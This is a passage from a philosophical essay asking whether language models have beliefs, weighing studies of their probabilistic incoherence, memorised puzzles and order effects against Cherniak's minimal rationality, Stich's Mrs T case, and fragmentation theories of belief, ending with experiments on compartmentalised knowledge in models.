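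Cho and Koshiyama also tested five models on the conjunction rule, and the models broke it on 0% to 10% of the 50 items. The same models did much worse on monotonicity, which requires a probability to keep rising, or keep falling, as evidence accumulates in one direction. They failed 27% to 47% of those 96 items. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that training corrects errors on one-step rules more easily than errors in reasoning over several steps. The gap may partly arise because monotonicity items give models more chances to fail. Each item has four steps and so at least three comparisons. If any slip counts as a failure, a 10% risk at each of three comparisons produces failures on 27% of items. Monotonicity also depends on judgments about evidence, such as whether a founder's tenth year of experience still improves a company's chances, whereas the conjunction rule holds whatever the facts are.

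*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models follow the law of total probability. For example, the chance that a train is late should equal the chance of snow times the chance of a late train if it snows, plus the chance of no snow times the chance of a late train if it doesn't. The paper reports that coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models. Some violations were persistent and specific to particular items, whereas random noise would have scattered them across items. These violations were unrelated to how long the model reasoned and tended to accompany wrong answers. People also make errors tied to particular items, and the Linda problem is the best-known example.

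*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that reported probabilities can be incoherent either because the underlying beliefs break the rules or because the method of measurement doesn't convey them faithfully. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), one version of the Qwen model's credences in a claim and its negation, which should sum to 1, were off by 0.293 when the researchers read them from first-token probabilities, but by 0.122 when the model wrote the numbers out. The weights were identical, so the difference came from the method alone. For Jev, a specialised model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, the figure was 0.064.

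Probabilities read from inside a model also break the rules. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes and found that the internal probabilities were exactly coherent in at most 0.21% of pairs for any model and subject. Exact coherence required meeting four conditions at once, and the probabilities often broke two of them. Almost any system that gives numbers, including a person who rounds to the nearest ten per cent, would fail a test that demands exact coherence.

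### Linda with the details changed

The Linda problem appears in so many textbooks and articles that a model can answer it correctly from memory. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave Jev the original problem 500 times, and it chose correctly every time. They then gave it an edited version with the same logical structure, and it chose wrongly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%. Over 30 further scenarios, 54% of its answers were wrong. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. On two of the 30, its accuracy was 0% or 100%, depending on which option came first.

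Imperatrice and colleagues say that this doesn't prove Jev memorised the original. A study of chatbots makes a stronger case for memorisation. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 famous puzzles and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious. In one, chameleons come in three colours, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Starting with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon, they can never all end up the same colour. The easy version has 15 purple and 15 yellow, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did well on the hard originals and badly on the easy versions, often repeating steps from the original solution. When Malek and colleagues kept the easy logic but replaced the chameleons with football fans, every model improved,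 which shows that the models could do the reasoning and that the familiar wording had interfered.

This makes success on published tests hard to interpret. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models ten questions from the psychology of belief. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, and the later and larger Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. The improvement could come from better reasoning or from better recall of well-known experiments. People who have taken a psychology course have the same advantage, and someone who remembers the answer to the Linda problem may still get a similar problem about a man called Bill wrong. But psychologists can look for people who have never heard of the Linda problem, whereas a language model's training data covers much of the internet and probably includes the problem many times.

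### The order of the questions

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, avoided some of these difficulties by giving models a task that people do well. A man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The respondent estimates how likely it is that the man is the doctor, learns that one of the two has performed surgery, and estimates again. Either first or last, the respondent also estimates how many doctors and how many nurses of that person's sex perform surgery. These figures determine what the second estimate should have been under Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a credence on new evidence.

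The 294 people in an earlier study came close to the correct answer, as did two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the order of the questions affected the answers of both the people and the models. The effect was 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every answer in one order is higher than every answer in the other. The scale compares ranks, so a small but regular shift can produce a large number. Claude's typical second estimate was 95% when the questions about surgery came last, and 100% every time when they came first.

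That shift occurs because the models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0%. If no nurse operates, whoever operated must be the doctor, so 100% is the only coherent answer. Claude gave that answer when its own 0% was already in the conversation. When the 0% came later, Claude had already answered 95%, which is inconsistent with 0%.

### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

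Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no amount of training can make language models fully coherent, because they choose an answer by how likely it is to come next. In his example, A and B can't both be true, just as two candidates can't both win the same election. The model divides its probability among three coherent sets of odds. When asked how likely A is, it gives each set's figure for A the same probability it gave that set.

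| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of odds | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second set | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third set | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If software always picks the most probable answer, the model gives 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". The last figure should be 70% to match the other two, but the model gives 30% because two sets of odds share that figure and together outweigh the first set. Someone who used these answers to price bets that pay 100 dollars would buy A for 30 dollars, buy B for 40, sell "A or B" for 30, and lose 40 dollars whoever won. A rational person with the same uncertainty would report the weighted averages, which add up correctly.

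The argument assumes that the model's probabilities for words are consistent with what the words mean, so that the figures for A, B and "A or B" come from the same sets of odds. It also assumes that the model remains unsure which number to say, giving every set of odds a weight below one half. Goldstein defends the second assumption by noting that people write many different things about likelihood and that training penalises extreme predictions.

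Neither point shows that the model can't learn to put most of its probability on "21%". Developers can fine-tune a model on forecasts and reward it by the Brier score, so that its expected reward is highest when its forecast is the weighted average. A model that reasons in writing can also list the three sets of odds and work out the average before it answers. Goldstein sets fine-tuning aside as irrelevant and allows that a model with such concentrated probabilities may be conceivable. His argument gives a good reason to expect incoherence from a system trained only to continue text, but "never" is too strong.

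He accepts that hardly any theory of belief demands perfect coherence, and that people may have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. But he attributes people's mistakes to noise or particular biases on top of a general tendency to reason well, and a model's mistakes to its simply following its word probabilities.

Goldstein's own example weakens that contrast. Suppose the software samples its answers instead of always picking the most probable one. Single answers will contradict each other, but a researcher who asks many times and averages will get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater find much the same pattern in people, apart from the pull towards 0.5. And an explanation in terms of word probabilities doesn't rule out one in terms of beliefs, just as an account of a woman's neurons doesn't rule out saying that she expects rain. An interpretivist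 needs to know how well the beliefs predict the answers. Goldstein's proof, even if sound, is about ideal rationality, which people also lack. He himself suggests that being coherent as often as people are might be enough for belief on some accounts, so researchers would need to measure how often the software is coherent.

He also considers whether coherent credences might exist inside the model, unaffected by its outputs. He replies that beliefs work together with desires to produce action, whereas a model's internal states lead to words only by making some words more probable. This objection is about what the states do, so it would apply even if they were perfectly coherent.

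He takes most seriously the reply that his argument concerns questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the earlier answers are part of the prompt, so a capable model that has said 30% for A and 40% for B can infer that it must say 70% for "A or B". Claude's estimates about the surgeon changed in this way once the conversation included the 0%. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses questions about future events to test coherence across separate chats and then, as a weaker requirement, within a single chat.

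Goldstein infers that each conversation might have its own believer, while the underlying model has no settled beliefs. *Revealed Rationality* similarly suggests that researchers test coherence within one assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that different roles ought to agree. But people also give different odds on different days. A woman might say on Monday that the chance of rain later in the week is 60%, then forget her answer and say 50% on Tuesday, with no new information. A bookmaker who dealt with her on both days could make a sure profit, but her friends would still treat her as one person with an unsteady opinion.

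## How much inference belief requires

The conjunction rule is one case of a broader rule that a claim must be at least as probable as any claim it follows from. A person with perfectly coherent credences would obey this rule in every case where one claim follows from another, including cases that mathematicians have spent centuries looking for. They would be logically omniscient, meaning that they would be certain of every logical truth and believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

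Logical omniscience is a by-product of a standard way of describing belief. A possible world is a complete way that things could be. Robert Stalnaker represents a person's beliefs at a given time as a set of possible worlds, the ones that her beliefs leave open. On his definition, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes, she believes P when that set "lacks any possible world in which P is false". Suppose a woman believes that it is raining, and that if it rains the dam will break. Rain and the dam give four kinds of world:

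| Raining | Dam breaks | Belief that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | none |
| yes | no | "If it rains, the dam will break" |
| no | yes | "It is raining" |
| no | no | "It is raining" |

The dam breaks in all the worlds that are left, so on this model she already believes that it will break, even if she has never thought about it. The model implies that people believe every consequence of their beliefs, a property called deductive closure. It also implies that everybody believes all mathematical truths, because these hold in every possible world. Credences have the same problem. A credence in a claim is the total probability of the worlds where the claim is true, which is always 1 for a theorem.

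People plainly aren't logically omniscient, but the evidence for this needs to be stated carefully. Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, points out that "credence" is a theoretical term, so nobody has observed a man's credence in a theorem falling short of 1. We observe him saying he doesn't know the 12th digit of pi, complaining about his change when he has miscounted it, or playing a stupid move at chess. Sometimes the trouble is only with words. A man in a T-shirt may say he doesn't know whether it is above 50 degrees Fahrenheit while being sure that it is above 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature.

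Schwarz's chess example is harder to explain away. He imagines making a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. A friend could point out that the bishop goes there and that both of his possible replies lose, but he would have known each of those steps already. Schwarz calls this a problem of access, not ignorance, because he had all the information but had not put it into a form he could act on.

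Stalnaker makes a similar point with a simple machine. Two whole numbers go in, one component registers whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Between them, the two components settle whether the sum is odd or even. But until an engineer adds a third component that combines their outputs, nothing the machine does can depend on the sum. If a system misses a consequence, then, it may lack the information, or it may have the information and fail to combine it. (Stalnaker's own solution to omniscience divides one person's beliefs into several separate states.)

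### Cherniak's minimum

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, used prediction to approach the question of how much logic a creature needs to have beliefs at all. In one story, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph his opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and then watches the opponent run to fetch the photograph. Holmes can predict this because he credits the opponent with a desire to keep the photograph, a belief that fire would destroy it, and enough sense to connect the two.

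An ideal standard would require a believer to draw every sound conclusion that, according to his beliefs, would help him get what he wants. Cherniak has three objections. First, we don't use this standard. Many people have wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of arithmetic. They can't tell, yet we don't deny that they accept the axioms. Second, if we did use it, no human being would count as having beliefs, and we would lose our only practical way of predicting one another. Third, it would be irrational even to try to meet it, because working through all those consequences would leave no time for more urgent tasks, including those necessary for survival.

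In a 1986 book with the same title, Cherniak estimated how long it would take to check that one's beliefs are consistent. The textbook method is a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. Two independent beliefs need four rows, as in the example of rain and the dam, and each further belief doubles the number, so 138 beliefs need 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton would still not have finished after twenty billion years. Other methods are much faster on many sets of beliefs, but nobody has found one that is fast on all of them.

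No finite thing, whether made of neurons or silicon, could meet the ideal standard. Cherniak says that even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy would fall short. This gives anyone who holds that models have beliefs a stronger argument than the parity argument, which relies on the failures of people in particular.

At the other extreme is a theory with no standard, under which a person believes whatever he would say yes to. He could agree that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, that he lives below the dam and that he doesn't want to drown, and then go back to bed. Under this theory, that would be consistent with his believing all four things, because those beliefs give us no reason to expect him to run or do anything except keep agreeing.

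Cherniak's condition lies between the two. A believer must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful given his beliefs and desires. Someone who only inferred "*p* and *p*" from *p*, and then longer strings of the same kind, would reason soundly but not usefully, and so would have no beliefs. Cherniak also requires the believer to avoid enough of the actions that make no sense given his beliefs. Otherwise, a creature that behaved at random would eventually do enough sensible things to qualify for any set of beliefs. This requirement also excludes the coin that answers "yes" on heads, whose answers are sometimes correct by luck.

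He separates what a believer must do from what a believer ought to do. A reasonable person ought to make every inference that is both useful and feasible for him. Someone who forgets to make an obvious one falls short of that norm but is still a believer.

Requiring "some" inferences is vague, and Dennett had already objected that there is no good reason to draw the line at any particular place short of perfection. Cherniak replies that we can draw it roughly by looking at the psychology of the particular creature. People find some inferences easier than others, and they don't have all their beliefs in mind at once. Suppose a man knows that his trumpet playing always angers the landlord. If he has this in mind while he plays and still can't conclude that the landlord will be angry, something is badly wrong with him. The lapse is much less serious if he has never considered the two facts together.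 So Cherniak sets a stricter standard for beliefs that someone has in mind at the same time.

For a language model, the closest counterpart to an active belief is probably a claim already in the conversation, as opposed to something the model learned in training. The estimates about the hospital surgeon fit this: Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably drew the consequence of its claim about nurses only when that claim was already in the conversation. By Cherniak's standard, overlooking it otherwise is the milder kind of lapse, although the step was a short one. (The "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" can't answer that B is A, also concerns facts learned in training.)

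### Mrs T

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich describes Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child. She had followed politics closely in her youth, and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot who had won a recent Senate race, then how long a president's term was, then who George Washington had been. Some weeks before she died, when asked, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated. But she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was.

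Stich admits to idealising the case a little. He reports that nearly everyone he asked said Mrs. T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. The poll was informal, but the answer is hard to disagree with.

Mrs T can't get from "assassinated" to "dead", but this doesn't mean she fails Cherniak's condition. The man below the dam has both of the beliefs he needs and doesn't combine them, whereas Mrs T no longer believes that assassinated people die, so she has nothing to combine with her belief about McKinley. Stich supposes that her ability to reason is intact, and that if someone could restore her other beliefs, the one about McKinley would lead to all the old conclusions again. She would pass a test of inference alone, even though she has lost the surrounding beliefs which, in Davidson's view too, give a belief its content.

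Forgetting George Washington surely didn't make her lose the belief, and neither did forgetting the length of a president's term. Forgetting what death is seems to have been enough on its own. The cases in between are harder to judge. If she had remembered that assassinated people are dead, but not that someone has to kill them, she would have believed that McKinley was dead, and perhaps something vague about how it happened. If she had remembered that someone shot him, but had come to think that people usually recover from being shot dead, it isn't clear what she would have believed about him.

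A principled list would separate what "assassinated" means from what people merely know about assassinations. Philosophers have been wary of such lists since 1951, when W. V. Quine argued that nobody had drawn a clear line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Stich's other examples also count against a sharp boundary. His eight-year-old son can say that E = mc², but Stich is strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief is very different from a physicist's. Stich also imagines future scientists who agree that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen, but whose theory of hydrogen is nothing like ours. People tend to answer "yes and no" when asked whether these scientists share our belief.

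Cherniak's account allows for this vagueness. He treats the inferences that go with a belief as a cluster, and a believer can fail to make almost any one of them but not all. The surrounding beliefs could form a similar cluster. Having a belief would then be a matter of degree, with Mrs T near the bottom, the eight-year-old above her and the physicist near the top.

When a language model states a fact but misses an immediate consequence of it, we can ask it about neighbouring facts, as Stich did with Mrs T. A current chatbot can say what an assassination is, what dying is and that McKinley is dead, so if it slips up about McKinley in the middle of a long task, it is much more like Schwarz at the chessboard than like Mrs T. A sceptic could reply that the model has simply learned each of these answers separately. A researcher could test this with facts that can't have been in the training text,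 for example by telling the model that an assassin killed an invented senator last night and asking how many votes the senator's party can count on this Friday. To get the number right, the model has to use both the senator's death and what it knows about legislatures.

### Easy deductions that people get wrong

People sometimes miss consequences even with every premise in front of them, as most of the students did with Wason's masked cards. Psychologists have found an equally stubborn error with syllogisms, which are short arguments from two premises to a conclusion. Compare these:

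- All birds lay eggs. Hens lay eggs. So hens are birds.
- All birds lay eggs. Turtles lay eggs. So turtles are birds.

Both arguments have the same invalid form. People are more inclined to accept the one about hens because they already think its conclusion is true. This is belief bias. Psychologists use the term "content effects" for both belief bias and the effects of subject matter on Wason's task.

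Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave people and language models the same kinds of problem. In their 2024 results, as summarised in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), the models showed the human bias on both syllogisms and Wason's task. Bertolazzi and colleagues found in the same year that models choosing among several conclusions to a syllogism favoured the plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises. In 2025, Balappanawar and colleagues extended the finding to various other rules of inference. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* looks for the cause in the models' internal representations of validity and plausibility.

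Companies have replaced the models in the 2024 studies several times since, so those scores are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The newer models in Cho and Koshiyama's tests, for example, seldom broke the conjunction rule. Even so, the bias is an odd thing to count against belief. A woman who accepts the argument about hens does so because she believes that hens are birds, so her mistake about what follows from the premises is rather good evidence that she has that belief.

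A model's mistake could be evidence in the same way only if the model favours the conclusion because it takes it to be true. It might instead favour "hens are birds" because sentences like that are common in its training text. Truth and frequency usually go together, but a researcher could separate them by using conclusions that are false but often repeated, such as "people use only ten per cent of their brains", and true ones that hardly anyone has written down. Familiarity can make a claim seem true to people too, so the best comparison would give people and models the same items.

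### Obvious to whom?

Calling a consequence "immediate" or "obvious" usually means that people see it at once. A model could reasonably fail a test of such consequences simply because different things are easy for it. The altered chameleon puzzle is an example, since no one would have guessed from watching people that a model would find the easy version harder.

Cherniak accepted that different creatures could find different inferences easy. In a companion paper, *Feasible Inferences*, he argued that very little of the human ordering from easy to hard can be shown in advance to hold for every agent. Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, thought this went too far, because it would allow a creature that could do advanced logic but couldn't infer A from "A and B". He argued that any creature able to grasp a theory must have the concept "and", with the usual rules for joining two claims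 and for separating them again. He made similar arguments for "or", "if" and "not".

Others have tried to define obviousness by the form of an inference. Nicholas Rescher counted as obvious whatever takes only a small number of steps. But the number of steps depends on which rules you start with, as Evnine points out, and nobody knows which rules people use, if they use any. A chain of obvious inferences can also lead to a conclusion that isn't obvious. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* adapts an example from Bjerring and Tang in which someone can see that one formula entails a second, and that the second entails a third, but not that the first entails the third. If believers had to believe every obvious consequence of their beliefs, they would also have to believe the obvious consequences of those consequences, and so on to the end of the longest proof, which would again require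 omniscience. Cherniak avoids this problem by requiring them to believe only some of the obvious consequences.

Evnine proposes that an inference is obvious if every rational creature must have a concept for which that inference is basic. He concedes that this still ties obviousness to a kind of mind, but a very broad kind that includes anything able to grasp theories or deliberate. This deals with the complaint that the standard was made for people. But few inferences count as obvious on this proposal, and "he was assassinated, so he is dead" isn't one of them. The standard also applies to a language model only if the model grasps theories, which a sceptic about its beliefs is likely to deny.

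A more practical approach is to find out which inferences are easy for the model itself. Researchers could give it the same type of inference in many plain settings, with the premises in the prompt, and see how often it succeeds. If it nearly always gets from "A and B" to A, a failure needs explaining, and might be a sign that the model never took "A and B" to be true. If it fails at that type of inference everywhere, a single failure is weak evidence about whether it holds the belief.

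Cherniak's minimum requires a believer to make some useful inferences, even if its nature makes few of them easy. This rules out a phrasebook, which can't draw any conclusions. Without this minimum, excusing a system for missing inferences that aren't feasible for it would excuse even the phrasebook, since no inference is feasible for it.

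## Knowledge held in separate compartments

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used the example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), where "roughly" means to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. He could act on any of them, but he never used all three together.

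Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs were fragmented, meaning they were divided into sets that were each fairly coherent but were used in different situations and could disagree. Something about how he stored or used his beliefs kept them "from appearing all at once".

Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone with Lewis's beliefs would behave. When asked which way is north, he points across the street if he is walking along Nassau Street, and along the track if he is on the train. To get from the street to the railroad, he sets off at a right angle. On the street he acts as if both ran east–west, and on the train as if both ran north–south. Either layout is possible, but nothing he does suits a town where all three beliefs are true, and it is hard to say what would. So Egan thinks it doesn't help to credit him with a single contradictory set of beliefs. Frank Ramsey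 had called belief a map by which we steer, and Egan takes up Seth Yalcin's suggestion that it is more like an atlas, with different pages for different occasions.

Lewis would have failed a test of integration about Princeton, but he still seems to have had beliefs about where the street and the railroad ran, because we can't describe his mistake without mentioning those beliefs.

### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

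Egan gives the example of Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. When asked to name the youngest von Trapp child, she says she doesn't know, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says, "Yes, of course." The same piece of information answers both questions. We can't explain both of her answers by saying that she was confident of it all along, or by saying that she wasn't.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man called Jack. When someone mentions his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans and can't come up with the name. Elga and Rayo compare him to an ordinary phone book, which makes it easy to find a number from a name but very slow to find a name from a number. In the early 1980s, hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which contained the same listings sorted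 by number.

People can also fail to use what they know when nobody has asked them a question. A friend of Egan's was watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the power went out. The friend went upstairs to check email instead and tried to turn on the computer. The trip upstairs makes sense only if the friend expected the computer to work. But the friend surely knew that computers need electricity, and the embarrassment people feel after such a mistake suggests that they knew better. Unlike Jack, who can't find the information when he looks for it, Egan's friend could have recalled it in a second but didn't try.

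### Different credences in different situations

Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) develops the atlas idea into a theory of decision. Standard decision theory gives a person one credence function, which assigns a credence to every claim. Elga and Rayo give her several, each tied to a choice condition, which is a type of situation in which she has to make a decision. They call the list of conditions and their functions an access table. Under their rule, she should choose the option with the best expected result according to the function for the condition she is in.

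Their example is a crossword solver who needs a six-letter word ending in "mt". She knows the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but it doesn't come to mind. Suppose a friend offers to pay her ten dollars if any English word ends in "mt", and she has to pay him ten if none does. With invented numbers, part of her access table might be:

| Choice condition | Credence that a word ends in "mt" | Average value of the bet |
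|---|---|---|
| Has "dreamt" in mind | 0.99 | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = $9.80 |
| Doesn't have it in mind | 0.10 | 0.10 × 10 − 0.90 × 10 = −$8.00 |

She should take the bet in one condition and refuse it in the other, and both choices are rational given the information she can access. But the 0.10 doesn't quite represent her opinion, because she was never confident that "dreamt" wasn't a word. Elga and Rayo say that her beliefs depend on the whole table, not on any single row.

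The table also lets Elga and Rayo require some logic without requiring all of it. With a single credence function, a person who respected every obvious inference would also have to respect every long chain of them. With several functions, the requirement can apply only to the sentences she has in mind together. If she understands "and" and has both "it is sunny and windy" and "it is sunny" in mind, her credences in them should obey the conjunction rule. If she is looking at a long formula and hasn't picked out its parts, the requirement doesn't yet apply to those parts.

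Elga and Rayo use such a table to describe thinking. In their example, Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty offers Watson a bet on a complicated sentence built from "it is sunny" and "it is windy". The bet costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson doesn't see that at first, so the bet looks good. He then works through the sentence part by part, and each part gives him a new piece of logical information, which Elga and Rayo add to every row of his table. By the end, every row gives the sentence a probability of zero, and he declines the bet.

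Even the local requirement is hard to meet. If a card player has the claims "it is an ace" and "it is a heart" in mind, her credence in "an ace or a heart" must be exactly 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. In *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021), Egan says everybody he knows would fail, and he suggests grading people on logic instead of passing or failing them. The Linda experiments support his claim. The students who saw only the two relevant statements presumably had both in mind, and most of them broke the local rule, unless they read "probable" in an everyday sense. Elga and Rayo offer that rule as a rational norm, so breaking it is not evidence that the students lacked beliefs about Linda.

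### Too much logic inside each compartment

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, object that dividing knowledge into compartments leaves the problem of logical omniscience within each compartment. In the theories of Lewis, Stalnaker, and Elga and Rayo, each compartment is built from possible worlds, so it already contains everything that follows from the information in it. Suppose a football fan knows that it is raining, and that if it rains, AC Milan's game will be cancelled. If these beliefs are in different compartments, he may not realise that the game is off. If they are in the same one, along with the rule for reasoning with "if", he must already know it. That seems plausible for one step of reasoning, but a logic student who has a few axioms and one or two rules in a single compartment must then know every theorem that they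 imply, including some with proofs nobody could follow.

One possible response is to divide the mind more finely, so that the student never has the axioms and the rules in the same compartment. Bjerring and Tang reply that people could then fail to draw any inference, however simple. For example, we could no longer expect someone who thinks that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, to think that it has many fountains.

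Elga and Rayo could answer that the student doesn't have the distant theorems in mind, so the local rule doesn't cover them. Bjerring and Tang doubt that this helps. Someone who is attending to "it is sunny", "it is windy" and the rule for "and" should accept "it is sunny and windy", then "it is windy, and it is sunny and windy", and so on. Every part of the longer sentence is already in mind, so it is unclear why the local rule wouldn't cover the whole sentence.

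This objection seems right against compartments with perfect logic inside them, but Lewis's beliefs about Princeton don't require perfect logic anywhere. Egan argues that we would need compartments even if we allowed a single set of beliefs to be inconsistent, because the man on Nassau Street follows two sensible maps rather than one impossible map. We could keep the separate maps and require only Cherniak's minimum of inference within each.

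### Can compartments excuse any inconsistency?

Someone could defend the coin that answers "yes" on heads and "no" on tails by saying that it has two compartments, one for heads and one for tails. This would fit every answer the coin ever gave. Egan warns that some way of pairing information with situations will always match whatever a subject does. If we allow any number of compartments, each with its own trigger, we only redescribe the behaviour in a more complicated way. He thinks there should be something a subject could do that would make it wrong to explain its behaviour by beliefs at all.

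Elga and Rayo propose that the conditions should be narrow enough to capture the subject's sensible behaviour but broad enough to describe it systematically. They don't require the compartments to correspond to parts of the brain, because they want to be able to say that two creatures built quite differently have the same information. According to Egan, Joseph Bendana and Eric Mandelbaum do want the compartments to match the way the mind stores its representations. That makes their theory easier to refute, but Egan suspects it may have trouble with people who use two compartments at once. Stalnaker described a shrewd chess player who can't explain what he does. In Egan's version, the player wins his own game while sincerely giving terrible advice to the people playing next to him.

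Whichever constraint we choose, positing a compartment should let us predict something we haven't already observed. Suppose a model says in English that Nassau Street runs east–west and in Chinese that it runs north–south. If it has a separate map for each language, its other answers in that language should fit the map. Asked whether you could walk along the street straight towards the sunset around an equinox, it should say yes in English and no in Chinese. A researcher could write down these predictions before asking. If some of the model's answers in Chinese fitted a north–south street and others an east–west one, there would be no second map, and calling the model fragmented would add nothing to calling it inconsistent.

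This defence would do little for Jev, the decision model whose accuracy on two scenarios depended entirely on which option came first. We could assume a separate compartment for each order, but we would learn nothing from that about the other 28 scenarios, where the order made no such difference. Conflicting answers also aren't always a sign of fragmentation. A person who says one thing in public and another in private may be aware of both answers and be choosing between them.

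The theory can also be useful when philosophers apply it with care. Greco applies it in *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence* to people who seem reasonably unsure what their own evidence supports, such as a juror who has read the evidence correctly but finds that other sensible jurors disagree. If we take such cases at face value, it can look reasonable to believe something while believing that one shouldn't. Greco avoids this conclusion by saying that evidence can be available for one task and unavailable for another. This explanation is only as good as our independent reasons to think the tasks differ in this way.

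### When people fail to use what they know

Philosophers' examples show that fragmentation is possible, and psychologists have produced similar lapses in experiments. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. Most of them didn't apply the story to the tumour until the experimenters told them it might help.

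The connection in that experiment was new to people, but the Moses illusion involves a fact they have known since childhood. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

People don't always revise related beliefs after a correction either. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a storage room, and a later one said that the room had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still used the paint to explain details of the fire. Egan describes the general pattern, in which someone draws conclusions from a claim, learns that the claim was unfounded and gives it up, but keeps some of the conclusions.

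He infers that new evidence often updates some of a person's compartments and not others. If it updated all of them, the compartments would grow more alike with every new fact, and it would be hard to explain how anyone became fragmented. He mentions Bendana and Mandelbaum's explanation, redundant representation, in which the mind stores the same information more than once, so a correction could reach one copy and miss another.

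Compartments can be useful. A driver in Baltimore doesn't need her knowledge of the streets of New Brunswick, and recalling it all would slow her down. Egan also thinks compartments can limit the damage when a person has an unreliable way of forming beliefs, since a false belief that guides only a few actions does less harm. So a test that required complete integration would set a standard that creatures with limited time are sometimes better off not meeting.

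### Separate copies in language models

Jack's one-way memory closely resembles the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in language models in 2024. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) still lists the curse among the best-known and best-replicated failures of frontier models. The paper didn't test for it, so it doesn't show how often the newest models make the mistake.

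Maxim Ifergan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the number of facts models with about seven billion weights knew in at least one language was more than three times the number they knew in the average language. In 2025 Omer Goldman and colleagues took facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia and asked frontier models about them in other languages. Models that didn't reason before answering consistently failed. In 2026 Nitay Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models could recite many facts in a Wikipedia-style passage but couldn't give them in answer to a question. These models had evidently stored the information but couldn't always retrieve it, which is also what we would say about Jack.

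Howe and Wingate tested whether a language model learns the same thing separately for each form it appears in. They copied a model's vocabulary up to eight times, so that "apple" could become eight unrelated tokens, and divided the training text evenly among the copies. This was like training on eight languages with the same grammar and meanings but no words in common. A model that detected the pattern could have learned everything once, but a model with 41.9 million weights needed five times as many training steps with eight vocabularies as with one to reach the same level of error. The slowdown grew with the number of vocabularies at every model size they tested, up to just under a billion weights.

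The models were capable of a better solution. When all the copies of a word started with the same numbers, the disadvantage disappeared, even though training could later have made the copies differ. Ordinary training, which starts the copies with unrelated numbers, didn't reach that solution.

In case the models just lacked evidence that the vocabularies matched, Howe and Wingate added passages that appeared twice, first in one vocabulary and then in another. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most conditions they learned the rest of the text no better than before. With eight vocabularies, the billion-weight model learned the rest better only when translations made up at least half of the training data. With two vocabularies, it never did. The model was like someone who can convert any direction on one map of Princeton to the other, but still keeps both maps.

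A further experiment tested facts about people. The researchers invented 15,000 individuals and trained models with 35 million weights on their birthplaces, employers and so on, in the form of short biographies, questions and answers, or both:

| Training text | Facts recalled when continuing a biography |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both forms, with a separate vocabulary for each | 51.5% |
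| Both forms, with one vocabulary | 18.8% |

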